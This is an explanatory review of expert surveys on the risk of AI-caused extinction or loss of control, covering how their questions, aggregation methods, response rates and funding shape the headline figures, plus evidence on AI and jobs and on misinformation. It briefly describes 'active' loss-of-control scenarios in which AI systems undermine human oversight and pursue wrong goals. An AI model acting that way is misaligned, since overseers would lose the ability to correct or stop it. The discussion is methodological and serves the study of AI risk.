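# Expert Surveys of Risk from Advanced AI and the Evidence on Job Automation and Information Pollution

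## What the surveys and the studies of harm measure

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) uses two kinds of evidence. Some researchers ask AI scientists, forecasters or economists how likely it is that AI will one day kill everyone, escape human control or put most people out of work. Others measure what has already happened, such as a fall in hiring or a growing share of machine-written text on the web. The recent history of the surveys starts with *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016). It reported a poll from 2012–13 in which experts gave roughly a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from human-level AI.

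Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists for numerical judgements about a quantity that nobody can yet measure. A well-run elicitation shows what the specialists believe, but nobody can check for decades whether they are right about the year 2100. In studies of payroll records or web pages, most of the facts are already available, and the dispute is about causes. For example, a company's records can show that it hired fewer junior programmers last year, but not whether it would have hired more without AI.

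### What counts as a catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. It brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

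"Existential catastrophe" is a wider term. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining it as extinction but rejects this, partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some point. That definition would also exclude a permanent tyranny, which would leave people alive but take away most of what they could have hoped for. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) for the research group AI Impacts, therefore asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that humanity loses power over its own future. Someone who thinks extinction nearly impossible but permanent disempowerment fairly likely could honestly answer 0.1% to the tournament's question and 20% to the AI Impacts question.

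In the institute's surveys, a global catastrophe means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. At today's population, that is over 800 million people. An existential catastrophe isn't necessarily a global one, because humanity could be permanently disempowered without anyone dying. Humanity could also recover from a global catastrophe, so it isn't always existential.

Experts' estimates depend heavily on which outcome they are asked about, even when the same people answer. According to Hadshar, the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% to an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to AI-caused extinction. The same institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also considered a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the median expert's probability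 of that event at 62% by 2050. A headline about "experts' estimate of AI disaster" could refer to any of these figures.

Loss of control is harder to pin down, since it describes who is in charge and leaves open how much harm follows. Broadly, it is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct advanced AI systems. Official definitions disagree on the details:

- For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject concentrates on "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and leaves mostly to another chapter the "passive" ones, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control drains away.
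- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts both active and passive scenarios under the one heading.
- The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Nothing in that wording makes the loss permanent.

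Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the literature and found no agreed meaning of "loss of control". They propose three degrees: "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable with great difficulty) and "strict" loss of control (permanent and as severe as extinction). A probability of "loss of control" that doesn't specify the degree could refer to any of them.

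P(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is also loosely defined. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put his at 10–20%, and has also said that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

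Surveys also differ in their deadlines and in what they tell respondents to take for granted:

| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Respondents must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | None ("in the long run") | Human-level AI exists |
| Grace and colleagues, first version | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Nothing |
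| Persuasion tournament | World population below 5,000 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Nothing |
| Persuasion tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Nothing |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress |

Answers in one row cannot be converted into answers in another, so the safest comparisons are between groups who answered the same question at about the same time.

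### Turning many answers into one number

Suppose five experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 13.2%, mostly because one expert answered 50%. If that expert had answered 90%, the mean would rise to 21.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

A third method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

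$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \bar{o} = (o_1 o_2 \cdots o_n)^{1/n}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}$$

The five answers convert to odds of about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The product of these odds is about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, and its fifth root, the geometric mean, is 0.036, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.5%.

So the same five people's answers yield 3.5%, 5% or 13.2%, depending on how they are combined. The median describes the typical respondent. The mean suits a reader who thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right probability. The geometric mean of the odds is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which barely changes an ordinary mean, but a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, compares several of these aggregates and leaves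 out the zeros.

### Wording, silence and assumptions

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording that shouldn't matter. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked others for the probability that machines would do so by given years. Answers to the first question put the 50% chance 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away.

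The response rate is the share of people invited who reply; Grace and colleagues had 15%. A low rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different opinions from the people who don't. This is called non-response bias, and a bigger sample doesn't remove it. Choosing whom to ask can have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, on a question adapted from one to which AI researchers had given 5%. Changes in the wording and a gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so it wasn't a random sample.

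A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else happens. Someone who sees a 50% chance that human-level AI ever arrives, and a 30% chance of disaster if it does, puts the overall chance of disaster by that route at 15%. Quoting the 30% without the condition makes their overall estimate look twice as high as it is.

### Jobs: exposure, use and cause

Studies of employment often begin with AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. For one widely used set of scores, the language model GPT-4 rated work tasks, with separate ratings for what a model could help with alone and what would need extra software. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that these scores don't measure whether workers use AI. An occupation can score high even if nobody in it has used a chatbot. A high score also doesn't show whether AI will replace the workers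 or make them more productive, and perhaps more in demand.

The scores also become outdated as AI improves. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes attempts to keep them current, including an index that rates occupations against successive stages of AI capability. Another project, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents real freelance jobs and records how they perform, but this still measures ability rather than adoption or job loss.

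To determine whether AI reduced employment, economists have to estimate what employment would have been without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so they infer it from a comparison group or an earlier trend. Suppose employment falls by 6% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 2% in others. Subtracting the second decline from the first, a method called difference-in-differences, gives an estimated reduction of four percentage points. This estimate is valid only if employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI.

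AI may not have caused the rise in unemployment risk among the workers most exposed to it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) tracks unemployment risk in the United States for occupations grouped by exposure to AI. In the most exposed groups, the risk began to climb in early 2022, then levelled off in the quarters after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Researchers who compared only 2021 with 2023 would find that exposed workers did worse, and might well attribute to ChatGPT a decline that began before its release. Higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could hit the same office jobs. The early rise doesn't show that AI has had no effect since, but a correlation between exposure and job loss is poor evidence of cause until someone has accounted for the earlier trend.

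### Information pollution

Information pollution is the spread of false, misleading or low-quality content that makes reliable information harder to find or trust. The term was used in policy before the current chatbots, notably in *Information Disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report commissioned by the Council of Europe. The report distinguishes misinformation (false, but spread without intent to harm), disinformation (false and meant to harm) and malinformation (true, but used to harm).

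None of these categories depends on who or what wrote the text. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) warns against treating synthetic content as disinformation. A machine-written page can be accurate, and may explain a medical question more clearly than a human-written one. A count of AI-written articles therefore measures how much text machines produce. It takes separate studies to find out how much of that text is false and whether anyone believed it. Even when people are deceived, AI may not have made the difference, because a voter who believed an AI-made video might also have believed a crude human-made one.

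### The questionnaire of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom cite an earlier survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Most polls between that survey and Müller and Bostrom's were each limited to a single conference.

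The pair wanted a wider range of views, so they wrote to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI; participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like ability); members of the Greek AI association; and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, defining it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The later AI Impacts surveys kept the label but required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

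The median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. The mean answer was 2081, because the form accepted years as late as 5000 and a few people gave very late dates. Respondents then had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that HLMI would exist.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for "on balance bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
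|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 17% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 13% | 18% |

The one-in-three figure is the sum of the 13% and the 18%, or 31%. Only the 18% refers to an existential catastrophe. It is also a mean, so it isn't directly comparable to the medians of later surveys, and it is conditional on HLMI being developed.

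The mix of respondents matters at least as much. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. Among the most cited authors, the two bad outcomes together came to 21%. Giving each group equal weight would lower the overall figure from 31% to about 28%.

Of those invited, 379 didn't reply. One of them, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused outright: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by email. Three answered. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to settle that. The published check compares only dates,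 so we don't know how dangerous the non-respondents thought HLMI would be.

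## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts sent its survey to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, whereas Müller and Bostrom relied heavily on their own conferences. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Newspapers usually quote its finding that the median researcher sees a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

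The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the team contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people replied, a response rate of 17%. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. Of the 18,459 people they could reach, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

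The team first offered $50 to one-twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk. However, the emails included some of the researchers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which could still have suggested the focus on risk.

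To keep the survey short, the team showed each person a random selection of the questions, so most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, but some readers mistook the low counts for people skipping awkward questions.

### Four ways of asking about extinction

Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One named "future AI advances" as the cause, and another named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third also named "future AI advances" but added "within the next 100 years".

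Almost all respondents also answered a version of Müller and Bostrom's question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which they again divided 100% among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the sample sizes for the three extinction questions come from Grace and colleagues.

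| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control question but 5% for the general question about future AI advances causing a catastrophe. This is odd, because losing control of AI is one of the ways those advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. The gap is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the loss-of-control question, and the median jumps from 5% to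 10% as that share passes one half. A four-point difference between groups of this size could well be chance. The rounding also makes the 5% median rather coarse. If a few more people in every hundred had answered 10% to the general question, its median would have been 10% too.

The means depend more on the question format. The "extremely bad" question has the lowest mean, 9%, even though it is the only one that had respondents assume HLMI would exist, probably because they also had to assign probability to four other outcomes. Müller and Bostrom got 18% with the same format, but with a much smaller sample and a less demanding definition of HLMI.

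In 2022, the mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave them at least 10%. Both figures fell in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%, as in 2016. That stability may be partly specific to these surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues asked 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors about similar outcomes and found a median of 2% for the worst one.

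In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. So a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well expect AI to turn out fine.

### Misinformation came first

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most people:

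- AI makes it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes (86%)
- AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion (79%)
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsens economic inequality (71%)

The scenario in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless received 47%. The scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions ranked tenth of the eleven scenarios by researchers' extreme concern.

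This ranking is consistent with the extinction answers. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the ratings don't separate the two. A respondent could be more concerned about deepfakes, which already exist, than about a takeover they consider 5% likely, even if they think the takeover would be far worse.

Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. They agreed much less about the speed of AI progress. When asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

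### Two dates for what should be one event

Some respondents forecast when HLMI would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task. Others forecast the "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

The forecast for occupations makes little sense given the forecast for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at the same time or soon after. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey. The gap was also large in earlier surveys, at 104 years in 2022 and more than 60 in 2016.

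Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the other question had also just estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could easily have made their forecasts decades later, though nobody has tested this.

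The HLMI forecasts also differed according to whether people supplied a year or a probability. One half of the respondents said in how many years HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half said how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median raw answers:

| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed period | Median answer |
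|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who were asked for a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while those asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two halves should have held similar beliefs. Grace and colleagues processed these answers to get the 17 and 34 years already mentioned, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The published 2047 combines the two.

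To produce that date, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$'s curve gives to HLMI by year $t$, the combined forecast is the average over all $n$ people:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $\bar{F}(t)$ reaches 50%.

Adamczewski redid this analysis with three changes to the calculation. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, took the median of the curves each year instead of the mean, and used a more flexible type of curve. The results were quite different:

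| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The new curves barely changed the aggregate forecast. The old ones had fitted some individuals badly (one person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%), but these errors mostly disappeared when the responses were combined. Using the median changed the forecast a good deal, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He is moderately confident about pooling the two questions, partly because people will quote a single date whatever the researchers do, and so far they have picked the earlier one. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported either date, and six of those gave only the earlier HLMI forecast.

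AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends Adamczewski's report, and he says the group plans to use his code for future surveys. Still, 2073 isn't obviously a better forecast than 2047. If people give incompatible answers to two versions of a question, averaging them produces a date in between, but we still don't know which version came closer to what they believe.

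Adamczewski's most useful addition is probably the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. On occupations alone, the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so hardly anyone's forecast is close to the middle of the distribution. He dealt only with timing, so none of this affects the 5%.

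### Objections to the questions and the funders

Soon after the 2023 results came out, several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who had declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built.

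The objection about HLMI applies to the "extremely bad" question but not to the three extinction questions, which don't make that assumption and had medians at least as high. His broader complaint is harder to settle, because asking about extinction at all may make it seem more plausible. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that half the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction appeared in the survey, even as an example. She also told *Scientific American* that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

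Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk draws attention away from urgent problems that already exist. Grace answered that the various concerns together are a reason for care. Van Erven is right that the survey doesn't specify a mechanism. Even the loss-of-control question gives a cause without describing a course of events. But the survey did let respondents express concern about more immediate problems, and they rated misinformation above everything else.

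Other critics focused on the funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with available resources, and many of its backers regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with its influence on the field's agenda.

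Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias in who took part, and she says it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. She has also published a detailed piece on counterarguments to the case for AI-caused extinction.

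These replies address the suspicion that someone skewed the results. Grace and colleagues also preregistered their analysis plan and released the anonymised data, which gives outsiders more ways to check the results. But funders can influence public debate without influencing a survey's answers, by paying for surveys about the subjects that worry them, and open data doesn't prevent this.

### Who replied

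The most serious question is whether the 85% of reachable researchers who did not respond would have answered differently. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email, and people eager to share their views. She also noted that the survey's list of publication venues left out the main AI ethics conferences.

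Grace and colleagues had looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Mitchell was right about seniority, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. But this seems to have made little difference to the answers. Of these authors, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their field.

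Women and people in Asia were also less likely to reply. Women's share of respondents was about two-thirds of their share of non-respondents. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only around a tenth of either group. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so more replies from Asia might have raised the overall estimate.

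Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four venues added in 2023 held similar views to authors from the original two. None of the four specialises in ethics, so this doesn't really address Mitchell's point about ethics conferences.

Grace's best evidence against a strong bias comes from people who had barely considered the subject. The team asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" or "a little", which the survey illustrated with phrases such as "It has come up in conversation a few times". Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had thought about the issue "a lot" or "a great deal" gave 9%. (An appendix to the paper also reports that 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome over 10%. That can't be right, because the same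 appendix gives their median as 5%.)

Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", and removing everyone with even a moderate interest leaves the median at 5%, so campaigners about AI risk did not produce that figure by flooding the survey. But this check can't show whether people who find the topic silly stayed away. Dietterich saw the questions and left, and he was probably not the only one, since 492 people opened the survey without answering anything. AI Impacts thinks such refusals had little effect, partly because extinction first came up on the third page, and partly because 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. In 2024 it asked people who declined the survey to give their reasons. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

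Non-response bias wouldn't have to be enormous to move the median. Suppose that 48% of the non-respondents would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of respondents. Then just under half of all the researchers would have done so, and the true median would be below 5%. That would still be a large share of the field, so the finding that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously is much less sensitive to this bias than the exact median is.

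The response rate is unremarkable. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting a response rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, and AI Impacts notes that a comparable 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%.

### What a guess is worth

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and that the disagreements and framing effects are signs of inaccuracy.

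Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Second, governments deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it forward are already acting on guesses, usually unstated ones. The first reason is strong because it depends only on the survey measuring opinion, which it does. The second is a reason for policymakers to listen to AI researchers, but not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. Grace recommends using the numbers as a prompt for more dedicated analysis.

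Some critics suspect that respondents write 5% when they mean a tiny chance, because in another study the public gave drastically lower answers when asked in a "1-in-X" format. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%.

Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, because the extinction questions also cover "disempowerment". She thinks it may be a small part, since some respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. Headlines reporting that "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity", as Scientific American summarized them, therefore overstate what respondents said.

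### The missing 2024 results

AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for more recent surveys, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them on its website as "coming soon!" in June 2026, and they appear to be unpublished as of early December. The group's latest available figures therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

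Opinion may have changed a lot since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress in 2023, but that question asked what would make people optimistic and offered no option to stop, so the wording may explain part of the increase.

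## The University College London survey of researchers' worries

AI Impacts has asked researchers four times how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. A team at University College London (UCL) thought that was the wrong question. In the summer of 2024, it asked thousands of researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk.

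The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the first results a year before that paper, in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, paid for the work.

The team started from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the AI, machine learning, computer vision and language sections of arXiv, an online archive popular with AI researchers. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent each two reminders, and offered no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team kept the 4,260 completed questionnaires from people who had answered "yes" on the consent form, and 3,718 of those people wrote something under the open question.

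This group is broader than the AI Impacts sample. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, although three-quarters said their job "mostly" involved AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents came from 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, but the questionnaire was only in English.

### What the researchers wrote

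Software for sorting the answers by topic proved unhelpful, so the team did it by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of this work and says that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Each answer could go into as many as three of them. These are some of the 50 categories in the published list:

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
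|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing opportunities |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
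| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No worries about AI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

The percentages in the full list add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into 1.4 categories. Somebody who wrote about extinction and unemployment would count in both categories. The 3.4% represents about 126 people who mentioned existential risk, alone or with other worries. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, but no single worry was mentioned by close to a majority.

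Some respondents explicitly rejected the idea. One, whose answer the team classified under malicious use, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and was more concerned about people using much less capable systems for their own benefit.

Respondents' worries varied with their opinions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). About half (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The paper reports that 5% of those who agreed were worried about "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype worried 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

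Researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. Some 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Under 1% of researchers didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Given a list, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. The comparison is rough because the public sample was British and the researcher sample was global, but the team checked the UK-based researchers separately and found no substantial differences.

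### A top worry and a probability

The finding that 3% of researchers name extinction as their top worry is consistent with the finding that the median researcher gives extinction or something comparable a 5% chance, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability.

A computer-vision researcher might put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, and the chance that fake videos will distort the next few elections at 90%. If the UCL team asked what worried her most, she might write "fake videos" and be counted under misinformation. If every AI researcher answered as she did, AI Impacts would still report 5%, but UCL would report that nobody named extinction. A researcher who put the chance of either outcome at 1% could still name extinction, because so much would be lost.

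Real respondents seem to think in much the same way, since misinformation also topped AI Impacts' list of concerns.

It's fair to wonder how seriously she takes her 5%. Since 5% of the world's population is about 400 million people, anyone who ranked dangers by multiplying probability by deaths would probably put extinction first. But most people tend to worry more about harms that are close or already visible. She may also have little confidence in a number she produced only to answer a questionnaire. The UCL result is some evidence that researchers don't hold these probabilities firmly, but it doesn't show what the probabilities are.

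### Adding the related categories

Karanam writes that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Existential risk combined with alignment and control comes to 7.4%. Adding advanced AI and disempowerment brings the total to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, the largest single category.

That total may count some people more than once, because one answer can be in several categories. If no answer was in more than one of the four categories, the true share is 10.4%. If the categories overlapped as much as possible, it is 4.0%, the share in the largest category.

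The paper has one clue about how much overlap to expect. Its four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, while O'Donovan and colleagues say that "nearly 25%" of answers were in at least one of them. The same proportion of overlap here would give a little under 10%. The overlap could easily be greater, though, since someone who fears extinction may well also say that AI will escape human control, whereas a coder would probably choose either "misuse" or "malicious use" rather than both.

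Not all of these people had a catastrophe in mind. The paper's example for alignment and control is making high-stakes decisions with AI whose alignment is unknown, and its "disempowerment" category is much milder than the permanent kind AI Impacts asked about. Some fears of catastrophe are probably in other categories, because the categories describe the source of a harm better than its size. Someone who thought terrorists would use AI to make a virus would belong under malicious use, and Karanam notes that few of the people who mentioned misuse gave specific examples.

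So 3.4% probably understates the share of researchers most worried about some kind of AI catastrophe, and 10% may overstate the share most worried about losing control of AI, though either figure is a small minority.

### The argument over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They say it treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides the diversity and uncertainty that are normal in science, and excludes people who would describe the risks differently.

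The last part of this objection, about other ways of describing the risks, seems the strongest. A survey that asks for the probability of extinction gets a number even from people who never think about it, whereas the UCL question shows what people choose to bring up. The claim about uncertainty is weaker. A list of different worries shows that researchers disagree, but it shows very little about how unsure each of them is. A probability at least expresses that uncertainty, and AI Impacts publishes the whole range of answers.

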